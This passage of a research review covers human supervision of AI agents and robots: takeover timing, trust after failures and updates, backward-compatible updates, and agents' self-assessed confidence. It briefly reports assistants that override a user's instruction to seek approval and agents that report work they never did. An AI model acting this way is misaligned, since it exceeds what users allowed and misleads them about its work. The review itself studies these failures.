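- *Likelihood*: A program learns from the clips to imitate the agent. The score is the average of log P(a|s), where P(a|s) is the probability that the program gives to the action the agent actually took in recordings the program has not seen. Higher is better.

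There are too many possible sets of clips to score them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of good sets and keeps the best results.

In a pilot study, participants watched a summary of an agent's driving and then tried to pick out the same agent from others that drove very differently. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with other scenes with collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. A summary can therefore mislead people even if a program learns correctly from it.

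The main experiment used a car on a simulated four-lane motorway. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy of either only accelerating or only slowing down. The 160 participants watched five clips with either high or low likelihood scores. For each of ten questions, they then watched two driving scenes that paused partway through and chose the one in which they would take control. Only five questions had a correct answer, which was the scene that paused just before the car acted badly. People who had seen the high-scoring clips did significantly better on these five (p = 0.02).

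This result supports the claim that some clips prepare people for takeovers better than others. Every participant watched clips, so it doesn't show that good clips teach people more than a plain description, such as "the car drives badly in the left lane". The fault was also of the kind Bansal and colleagues found easiest to learn, because it depended on one visible feature and occurred every time the car entered the lane.

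Participants also had to choose one scene from each pair, so they never had to decide whether taking over was worthwhile. Someone who would grab the wheel every few seconds and someone who would never touch it could both get all five questions right. The experiment measured whether people could tell which of two situations needed them more, but users also need to know when the need is great enough to take over.

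We also don't know whether the likelihood score would work as well for other agents. Menkes and colleagues argue that users don't need to know about harmless quirks, such as a car changing lanes for no reason on an empty road. But the likelihood score gives harmless actions the same weight as dangerous ones. It probably worked here because the car behaved so differently in the left lane that a program trained without left-lane clips would have predicted its actions badly. If an agent rarely goes wrong, a set of clips could leave out its failures and still score well. Menkes and colleagues have not yet tested the other two scores on people making takeover decisions.

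Researchers have also tried to teach people when to rely on AI that gives single judgements. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), online workers practised on examples chosen to reveal where the AI was weak. Only around half correctly identified where it made errors, and those people performed better as a result. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) added written descriptions of when to rely on the AI. The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4% when people looked for traffic lights in road images, but had no additional effect when people answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

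On the road images, people and the AI were each right about 79% of the time when working alone, so people could gain by learning when to rely on their own judgment. On MMLU, the gap between people and the AI was 20 percentage points. People who worked with the AI scored around 75%, slightly above the AI alone, with or without the lessons. When one is much better than the other, knowing the AI's weaknesses may rarely improve the answer.

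### What a paused clip leaves out

Huang and colleagues used still scenes, and Menkes and colleagues paused their clips at the moment of decision. Both methods let participants think for as long as they like, while drivers often have only a second or two to decide.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, measured how much this matters. They first asked 315 people in China to rate how good or bad various outcomes would be, such as following a car's correct advice to avoid another vehicle, or ignoring it. They then put 54 people in a driving simulator, where the car gave advice about collisions, overtaking and routes, and the picture froze until the driver pressed a key. The drivers' choices were worth 15.4% less, by these ratings, than the best possible choices. Another 54 people had a time limit, with a car whose advice was right 90% of the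 time:

| Time to decide | Shortfall from the best choices |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |

When time was short, people followed the car's advice more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two tasks. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." Teaching drivers about the car's weaknesses is of little use under that pressure unless they can apply the lesson almost automatically.

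The trend across the three time limits is fairly convincing because the same people experienced all of them. The 15.4% figure is less comparable because it came from different people and is an average across cars with three levels of accuracy. Also, the participants only pressed keys to accept or reject advice and never had to steer.

A real takeover also takes time to carry out. Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the car's request until manual driving starts, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving research. Some count manual driving as starting when the driver physically re-engages with the controls, and others when the driver begins to control the car consciously. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found an average takeover time of 2.5 to 3 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 75 metres in 2.5 seconds.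 Menkes and colleagues paused their clips when the car was about to act badly, and a driver who waits until that point may be too late to prevent the harm.

Knowing an agent's limitations in advance is more valuable when taking over takes time. A driver who knows about the car's limitation in the left lane can get ready as the car moves into it. But a quick takeover is not necessarily safe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that takeover time varies greatly with the conditions, and that safety also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. When drivers take over on their own initiative, there is often no takeover request from which to measure the delay.

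Participants who watch paused clips also know when to decide, whereas people who supervise an agent have to notice the moment themselves. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm that was learning three tasks. A separately trained agent estimated how good each state and action was. By these estimates, the robot's actions were about as good just before people stepped in as at other times. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer stretch. This is a sensible way to help a stuck robot, but it would not catch a coding agent that moves quickly through a migration while corrupting the data.

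Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than the actions of the separately trained agent and did not consistently improve the robot's position. This doesn't show that people did worse than the robot they took over from, which was still learning. Some corrections may also have scored badly because they followed a different but workable strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side.

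Clearer evidence that intervening too often can make things worse comes from an automated controller rather than from users. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tested a program that overrides the actions of agents that use software tools. When the program intervened at 93% of opportunities, the overall score fell by 0.071 compared with leaving the agent alone. A version with a rule for when to stop intervening did so at 23% of opportunities and raised the score by 0.034. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more tended to do worse (correlation −0.77), though the paper cautions that frequency may not be the only reason.

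Agents often do better with human help than alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which systems that let a person steer a web or computer agent outperformed fully autonomous ones. These studies compare whole systems, so they show that human involvement helped overall, but not that each intervention was worthwhile.

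## How do beliefs change when an agent fails or is updated?

A user who knows when to take over from an agent has to keep that knowledge current, because each success or failure is further evidence of what the agent can do. A developer's update can also change where the agent fails without changing how it looks to the user.

### What a single failure does

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured how one failure changes people's expectations of a robot arm. They showed Prolific participants videos of the arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin, and analysed the results of 326 participants. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers scored confidence as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin,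 giving a range of −5 to 5.

Each person first saw one of 11 videos. The average score then changed as follows for six of them:

| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze before reaching it | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler instead | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos instead | +0.19 |
| Threw away the bottle, as intended | +1.31 |

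People lost more confidence in the robot when it fumbled the bottle, which did no harm, than when it threw away a stapler. Violette and colleagues suggest that a robot that picks the wrong object still shows it can pick things up and put them down. Also, 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the bin missed the mistake and counted it as a success. The evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak, because the overall difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.034 before, 0.068 after).

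Everyone then watched two successes. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had shown only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest. The latter group included people whose first video had shown the robot fail and then succeed.

Switching to the coin and back was reasonable. Someone who starts out considering every success rate equally likely should put the robot's chance of success at 1/3 after one failure, which makes the coin the better bet. If two successes follow, the estimate rises to 3/5, and the robot becomes the better bet. After three successes and no failure, the estimate would be 4/5. Losing trust after a failure is therefore not an overreaction in itself, and neither is a small gap in trust that remains after later successes.

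People may react too little to how often a system fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool, earning $0.50 each time it drew the right diagram. The rules made it best to bid exactly what each chance was worth to them.

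Participants bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one error in ten examples, $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Between one error and five, the success rate they saw fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%, but bids fell by only 22%. Bids don't measure beliefs directly, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have disliked the gamble. But doubts about their own instructions would have lowered all three bids by the same proportion, so they wouldn't explain why bids fell less than the success rate. Participants may have already had firm opinions of AI tools that ten examples did little to change.

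Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on complex ones. The averages were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). In contrast, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people lowered their estimate of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy question. Anthis and colleagues suggest the pattern of errors was easy to see in their experiment because the tasks ran in order of difficulty. People may not mind a tool making unusual errors if they can tell where it will make them. The tool produced one diagram at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to errors in the middle of an agent's work.

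### Early errors and late errors

The order of errors can matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that good and bad first impressions can affect how people rely on an intelligent system and how they think it works. That would give early errors extra weight. But Violette and colleagues cite evidence that people judge robots mainly by their most recent performance, and they warn that trust is unlikely to stay high if the robot keeps failing.

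The order of an agent's successes and failures should matter only if the agent can change. Suppose a coding agent fails three of ten migrations. If it stayed the same, the record is equally bad whether the failures came first or last. But if its developer updated it after the third migration and the next seven succeeded, the user has some reason to think it improved. If its success rate were still 70%, it would get seven in a row right only about 8% of the time. A user who never learns about the update can't distinguish between these two cases.

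Repeated errors also make people less willing to delegate. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks, and their willingness to give it the work again fell after as few as two errors. Apologetic facial and spoken expressions restored some trust. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which makes sense because an apology is poor evidence that the robot will do better next time.

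### Did the update help?

Users sometimes update an agent by correcting it, and then have to judge whether the correction worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 308 people through Prolific and analysed results from 280.

The agent moved around a grid, where it could collect coloured balls, step in lava or reach a goal. Participants knew the scoring: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and marked the actions they would have taken instead. The system then picked the policy, from a small ready-made set, that best matched all their corrections so far. The researchers told participants that the new policy could still be worse overall.

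Participants learned about the update in one of four ways:

- The *replay* group (62 people) saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The *contrast* group (73 people) saw both agents on the board where their scores differed most. This follows the same idea as summaries that show where two agents disagree.
- The *random* group (76 people) saw both agents on a randomly chosen board.
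- The control group (69 people) only read that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update automatically.

People in the first three groups chose whether to keep each update. A choice counted as correct if it favoured the agent with the higher average score over 18 boards. The contrast group made significantly more correct choices than each of the others. The difference was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, the contrast group kept the old agent 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the replay group (p = 0.0002).

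The replay group was better at judging the board it had seen. When an update helped on that board, the replay group chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrast group. In the control group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board, but only 65% helped on average across boards.

Solomon and colleagues attribute many of the errors to people's assumption that feedback always helps. But the replay group had another reason to be wrong. The system had picked the new policy because it matched participants' corrections, so the policy was likely to look good on the board where they had made those corrections. People who believed what they saw would have accepted many harmful updates even if they had assumed nothing about feedback.

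The test statistics are too large to come from one result per person, so the researchers must have counted each judgement separately. Judgements from the same person are probably correlated, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. A gap of 30 percentage points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the trained agent should play for a bonus. The contrast group chose the agent most often. Its lead over the random group was significant (p = 0.02), but its leads over the replay group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were only marginal, even with one-sided tests, which have a lower bar for significance. The contrast group was also the only one in which people who delegated had significantly better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006). This is better evidence of calibration than the number who delegated,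 because delegating more only helps if the agent plays well enough to justify it.

Participants also rated the agent's skill against their own, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The contrast group's average rating was 3.64, significantly higher than the replay group's 3.13 and the control group's 3.09. The higher rating was partly justified, since the contrast group's final agents scored more points on average than the control group's (9.77 against 8.11). All the groups still thought they played better than the agent, as the researchers intended when they designed the task.

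Participants' satisfaction ratings did not reflect which demonstrations worked best. On a short version of the explanation satisfaction scale, the replay group averaged 4.98, the contrast group 4.90 and the random group 4.61, with no significant differences. The replay group gave significantly higher ratings than the contrast group for how well the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55). This was reasonable, because the replay did show that effect, though only on one board.

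The contrast method has to score both agents on many boards to find the one with the largest difference, which is a practical weakness because a designer who has those scores could simply tell users which agent has the higher average. The clip could also mislead users. If an update gained one point on each of 17 boards and lost ten on the last, the average would rise, but the user would see only the loss. Demonstrations are more useful when a user cares about something the score leaves out, but then choosing a clip by score may not produce the right one.

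### A better system can make a worse team

An update can improve an agent and still leave its user worse off. Suppose a developer's update raises the coding agent's success rate on migrations from 70% to 95% but lowers it on routine steps from 98% to 96%. Overall, failures fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 steps. User B checks every migration and catches all the failures there, but doesn't check routine steps, so the number of failures B misses rises from 18 to 36 per 1,000 steps.

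*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor, who still trusts it for them, accepts bad advice.

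An update is *compatible* if it gets right everything that the old version got right. Few updates achieve this completely, so Bansal and colleagues define a score for how close one comes:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

They tested the effect on people with a game in which Mechanical Turk workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the game work out the answer, which earned nothing. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which kinds Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

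The AI agent, Marvin, was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its recommendations would break even on average. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85% for some players. After a compatible update, Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares, while an incompatible update introduced errors on other objects.

These payoffs explain why compatibility matters so much. Suppose a player has learned exactly where Marvin fails, and an incompatible update moves all his errors to objects he used to get right. The player's expected earnings per 100 objects would be:

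| Situation | Earnings |
|---|---|
| Before the update | $3.20 |
| After a compatible update, with the old habits | $3.20 |
| After an incompatible update, with the old habits | $0.20 |
| After either update, once the player has learned the new errors | $3.40 |

A player who keeps the old habits accepts 80 recommendations, 15 of which are now wrong, and earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. The compatibility score is 65/80, or 0.81, even though Marvin is more accurate than before.

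In the experiment, players with the incompatible update did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn his errors again. Players with the compatible update did better. An incompatible update can still be worthwhile if people use the new version for long enough to make up for the relearning. Players found out immediately whether each decision was right. A programmer may not discover a bad migration for weeks, which would make relearning slower.

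Ordinary training doesn't guarantee compatible updates, in which the new model stays right where the old one was right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. But its compatibility score was 0.40, meaning the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right.

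Their remedy changes the quantity that training tries to minimise. If L is the usual penalty for errors, they add a further penalty D, which is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right:

L_c = L + λD

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding new errors. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users, aiming for a better trade-off for each. These methods protect what users already know about a system, but they were designed for systems that make single judgements with known correct answers. Open-ended work such as coding has no comparable list of cases to preserve.

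### When worse answers leave trust unchanged

Users can relearn which errors an agent makes only if they notice that something has changed. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that keeps running estimates of how trustworthy a chatbot is and how much the user trusts it. The system warns the user when the two estimates diverge.

Fifteen people, including professionals and doctoral students, used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden human operator sometimes added flaws to its answers. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and rated features such as its reliability. The system combined these decisions and ratings into a trust score between 0 and 1, with about 85% of the weight on whether they accepted the answer.

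Participants' trust scores stayed the same on 16 of the 25 occasions when the operator's changes lowered the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. This pattern held for both experts and non-experts. Among non-experts in the financial tasks, the average score rose slightly. A standard warning to check the output also had little effect on its own. It left scores unchanged in 21 of the 26 cases where the system classified the participant as trusting the chatbot too much.

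Ding and colleagues say that their results describe the test system and not its users, so the results do not show that people ignored bad answers. The study was not designed to establish causes. The operator chose when to intervene, often after a participant's trust had fallen, so the effects of the interventions are hard to separate from the effects of whatever prompted them. The operator also judged how serious each flaw was, and the formulas that turned these judgements into scores were plausible guesses that the researchers had not validated.

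Participants who left their score unchanged after a flaw were not always mistaken, either. The system started the chatbot at 0.925, its model's score on a general knowledge benchmark, while participants started at 0.658 on average. In one session, the system lowered the chatbot's score to 0.730 after the first flaw, which brought it closer to the participant's own estimate. By the system's measure, that participant had little reason to lower their estimate.

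Users may adjust their beliefs more after minor failures than after severe ones, which may be harder to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate descriptions of failures, such as an agent reporting work it never did. The users thought that the more severe failures were harder to notice. These are opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Corrections may reveal failures that users had missed. In the CRiDiT sessions, trust fell after three of nine corrected answers, perhaps for this reason.

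### When correct work still loses trust

Trust can also fall while an agent's work stays correct. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents Proactivity-Gym, a simulated test environment for assistants that act before their users ask. It also reports a study of 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models. Participants read logs of how four assistants behaved over an imaginary week and rated their trust in them from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

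In one log, the user tells an assistant to always get confirmation before adding language review sessions to a calendar. On day 2 it asks first. On day 4 it books a suitable slot without asking, then reports what it did. The session causes no conflict and the details are right. In other logs, the assistant keeps asking for approval even though the user has told it to go ahead.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an assistant that had respected the user's wish then ignored it, but rose by only 1.27 when an assistant returned to respecting the wish. When the assistant respected the wish, ignored it and then respected it again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the last action as highly appropriate (4.71), so they had noticed the return to good behaviour. One explained that there had been no major harm, "but my trust declined because it handled things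 differently from what was requested."

If competence means producing the right calendar entry, trust changed independently of it. A user can be confident that the next entry will be correct and still not want to let the assistant manage the calendar. But following instructions is also an ability, and an assistant that ignores one instruction may ignore another where the result matters more. The loss of trust could be a reasonable response to new evidence. Participants didn't rate the assistant's competence separately during the week, so the study can't show whether their estimates of its skill also fell.

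The size of the changes is also uncertain. Participants imagined being the user and had nothing at stake. The survey also reminded them of their earlier ratings, which may have encouraged them to report a change. Real users do report something similar. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people regretted delegating to an agent that had exceeded its authority, even when they rated the result a success.

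People objected much more to an assistant that did too much than to one that asked too often. In some comparisons, participants chose between an assistant that respected the user's wish about approving actions but left out a detail, and one that did complete work but ignored the wish. They chose the assistant that respected the wish 68.3% of the time when the user wanted to approve actions first, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told it to go ahead without asking.

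Language models judged trust differently from the human participants. When Oh and colleagues had two models rate agents in Proactivity-Gym, the trust ratings largely tracked the quality of the work (a correlation of 0.70). An agent based on Claude Opus 5 matched the user's preference about when to ask only 52.4% of the time, but the models still rated it 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was. A developer who relied on such ratings could easily miss the loss of trust that the human participants reported.

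## What happens when the agent describes its own proficiency?

Users have to judge an agent from limited experience, and an update can make that experience out of date. The agent could help by giving a *self-assessment*, its own statement of how likely it is to succeed or how well it has done. Texts that a separate model writes about an agent, such as SySLLM's summaries, are not self-assessments.

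Norton and colleagues distinguish self-assessments by when the agent makes them:

- A *forecast* comes before the task and helps the user decide whether to delegate it. A coding agent might give itself a 70% chance of completing a database migration.
- A *confidence signal* comes during the task and helps the user decide whether to step in. The agent might warn that a table does not have the structure it expected.
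- An *account of success* comes after the task and helps the user decide whether to check the result. The agent might report that the migration is complete and the data are intact.

### How a robot can forecast its own success

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It divides an agent's confidence into five factors:

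- *Outcome assessment*: how the results the agent expects compare with those the user wants
- *Solver quality*: how good a plan the agent can find with the computing power it has
- *Model quality*: how well the agent's model of the world matches reality
- *Alignment quality*: how well the agent's version of the task matches what the user meant
- *Past experience*: how the agent did on similar tasks before

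They explain in detail how to calculate the first two and discuss why the other three are harder.

In outcome assessment, the agent simulates the task many times and compares the spread of results with the user's requirement. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the average reward, which many agents already estimate, is not enough because it doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. The reward numbers are also partly arbitrary, since doubling them all would double the average without changing what the agent does.

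Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, give the example of a user who wants a robot to finish within 60 seconds. Their method weighs the runs that meet this limit against those that miss it:

ratio = Σ (margin × probability) / Σ (shortfall × probability)

The margin is how far inside the limit a run finishes, and the shortfall is how far outside. The method converts this ratio to a score and then to a label, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Suppose two robots each simulate the task 100 times:

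| | Robot F | Robot G |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken in 80 of the runs | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Time taken in the other 20 | 70 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Expected margin | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Expected shortfall | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Ratio | 4 | 0.8 |

Both robots have an 80% chance of finishing on time, but G reports less confidence because its late runs are so late. This suits a user for whom a long delay is much worse than a short one. But G's label could mislead a user who only wants to know the chance of meeting the deadline. If the user extends the deadline to 75 seconds, F is never late and reports the highest possible confidence, although the robot has not changed.

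The forecast is also only as accurate as the simulation. If the robot's map leaves out a crater, the simulated robot will never fall into it, however many times it runs the task.

### Do forecasts help people decide who should drive?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested such forecasts on 155 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person guided a simulated robot across a grid world 31 squares long, most of which was dark until the robot explored it. They could switch at any time between driving the robot by hand and letting it drive itself, or abandon the task. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

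In some tasks, participants first saw a forecast such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The researchers randomly assigned each participant either forecasts from 100 simulations or labels picked at random. They also assigned each participant a robot that drove well or one that made random moves about half the time. No participant knew which kind of forecast or robot they had. Everyone also did tasks with no forecast.

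| | Simulation-based forecast, compared with none | Good driving, compared with erratic driving |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | Fewer (p < 0.0001) | Fewer (p < 0.0001) |
| Trust in the robot's capability | No significant difference (p = 0.06) | Higher by 1.13 standard deviations |
| Trust in the robot's reliability | No significant difference (p = 0.25) | Higher by 1.0 standard deviations |

The forecasts reduced failures modestly. The test result implies a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of about 0.15, although the paper reports 0.22. People also abandoned more tasks when they saw a forecast, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned tasks rather than successes. The p-value is too small because the test treated every task as independent, though each person did about eight.

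Conlon and colleagues describe the effect on trust as a small increase, but neither difference was significant, even with one-sided tests. The forecasts may still have worked, because a good forecast should raise trust in the robot on easy maps and lower it on hard ones. Participants rated their trust only once for each set of four tasks, so these changes could have cancelled out in the average.

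Participants' choices show the effect of the forecasts more clearly. The researchers measured how much of the driving the robot did:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves)

People did more of the driving themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" forecast than after a "good" or "very good" one. But they tended to follow the forecast whether or not it was accurate. An inaccurate forecast could therefore lead people to take over when they should not, or to leave the robot alone when it needs help. The study does not show how much harm this did, because its tests of failures and trust excluded the random forecasts.

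People let the robot do some of the driving even after poor forecasts. Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether this reflects a bias towards automation, but the bonus scheme could also explain it. Participants started each task with five points and lost all five if they failed, three if they abandoned the task, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Driving 30 squares by hand would leave them with two points. Letting the robot drive would earn more on average if it had over a 40% chance of success.

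The forecasts may also have been too optimistic for the erratic robots. The paper describes simulations that used the robot's normal policy and does not mention any allowance for the random moves. Without one, some participants would have received confident forecasts from robots that were about to move into craters.

*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a later paper, reports that a robot's self-assessments in an online navigation task improved performance, helped people choose when to rely on the robot, and increased trust. The evidence is stronger for better choices than for greater trust, since the first paper found clear evidence only for better choices. Neither paper shows how programmers would respond to a forecast from a coding agent whose work they can inspect.

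### Updating the forecast during the task

Falling debris or damage to the robot can make a forecast wrong soon after the task begins. Rerunning all the simulations at every step would keep the forecast current, but could take too much computing power. Conlon and colleagues (2024) therefore propose rerunning them only when something surprising happens.

The robot compares what it observes with what its model predicted. Its *surprise index* is the total probability the model assigned to outcomes less likely than the observed one. If the model assigned a 2% chance to positions less likely than the robot's actual position, the index is 0.02, which means the position is very surprising. When the index falls below a threshold that the designer chooses, the robot simulates the rest of the task and reports a new forecast. The new forecast may be better than the old one, in which case the user can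 give the robot more freedom.

The researchers tested the method on simulated and real robots and demonstrated it with a human supervisor, but the demonstration doesn't show whether supervisors make better decisions with it. The method also makes a new forecast only after something unexpected happens, which will be too late if the first unexpected thing is a crater.

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which designers list the assumptions behind a robot's decisions and write checks for them. For example, a robot that arranges blocks might assume that nobody has moved its camera. The robot uses data from past runs to learn how its performance changes when an assumption fails. The method predicted performance accurately for two simulated robots that navigated and a real one that arranged blocks, including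 when conditions changed partway through. But it relies on designers to think of the right assumptions, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the time this takes could instead go into building a better robot.

### Trusting a system that asks for help

A system that detects its own mistakes can deserve more trust than an equally accurate one that doesn't. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two image classifiers, each right 80% of the time. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is correct. The other had a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct.

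In each session, participants worked with one classifier on 50 images. For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves. They then saw its label and confidence, and rated their trust in the classifier. In the first of two rounds, trust was about 34% higher in the classifier that assessed itself better (p = 0.0002). Overall, the researchers estimate that better self-assessment improved trust by about 40% and the team's performance by about 5%.

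This increase in trust is reasonable. Each classifier would make about ten mistakes in 50 images, but a user who knows which ten can correct them and leave the other 40 alone. Users could have more trust in the classifier that assesses itself more accurately without thinking it labels images any better.

But each round had only eight participants, recruited at the researchers' own laboratory. The classifiers differed both in the confidence they displayed and in when they asked for help, so either difference could have caused the increase in trust. Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar task in which showing confidence did not increase trust. They suspect that its confidence scores were too inaccurate. The classifiers also made single judgements, so the results may not apply to agents.

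### Half the users did not notice the score

A confidence signal can help people only if they notice it. In *AI2T*, Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger (2024) studied an agent that people teach to solve arithmetic problems step by step. The agent turns what it learns into a program for tutoring students. Its teacher demonstrates some solutions, marks the agent's own attempts right or wrong, and must decide when to stop training it. To help the teacher decide, the agent shows how certain it is about each step it proposes.

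The researchers ran two studies of ten people each, most of them graduate students, and never pointed out the certainty scores. In the first study, the scores appeared only on a diagram of possible solutions, and no participant mentioned them. In the second, they also appeared beside the buttons for marking each step. Five participants said they noticed the scores, and four said they used them to decide when to stop. The new position may have helped, but the interface changed in other ways too, and only the second study asked every participant about the scores.

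The four who used the scores took low certainty as a sign that the agent needed more practice on similar problems. One said they "definitely would have stopped teaching it earlier" without the scores. Three of the four taught the agent to solve 100 new addition problems and 100 new fraction problems perfectly, compared with two of the other six participants. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

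Users also have to know how to read the scores. In simulations, steps with 100% certainty were right at least 99.8% of the time, but steps with at least 90% certainty were right only 93% of the time for addition and 96% for fractions. A screenshot in the paper shows two wrong steps with 97% certainty. A teacher who considers 97% good enough would stop too early, because even a small rate of wrong steps could mislead students. One participant who used the scores stopped when the agent could handle only 88.5% of the situations in the fractions test.

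### Can language-model agents tell when they have failed?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence after finishing a task. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to more recent ones such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

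To measure *calibration*, the researchers grouped the results by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence, c̄, with its success rate, ȳ:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n / N) |ȳ − c̄|

Here n is the number of results in the group and N is the total. *Discrimination* is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the agent gives the success higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5.

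An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table below shows three ways the coding agent could report its confidence over 1,000 steps, assuming it still succeeds on 98% of routine steps and 70% of migrations. Ties count as half for discrimination. The last column shows the *Brier score*, 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

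| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.2% for every step | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.954 |
| 98% for routine steps, 70% for migrations | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.961 |
| 99% for routine steps, 90% for migrations | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.957 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which steps to check. The third is overconfident, especially about migrations, but a user could still find most of its failures by checking the lower-confidence steps. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, as their overall measure of predictability. The score barely differs among these three agents because failures are rare.

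Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and was particularly good for Claude models on both benchmarks. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. A recent agent may therefore show fairly accurately how often it succeeds but do little to help the user find its failures. This may be because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to recognise, but the study did not test this explanation.

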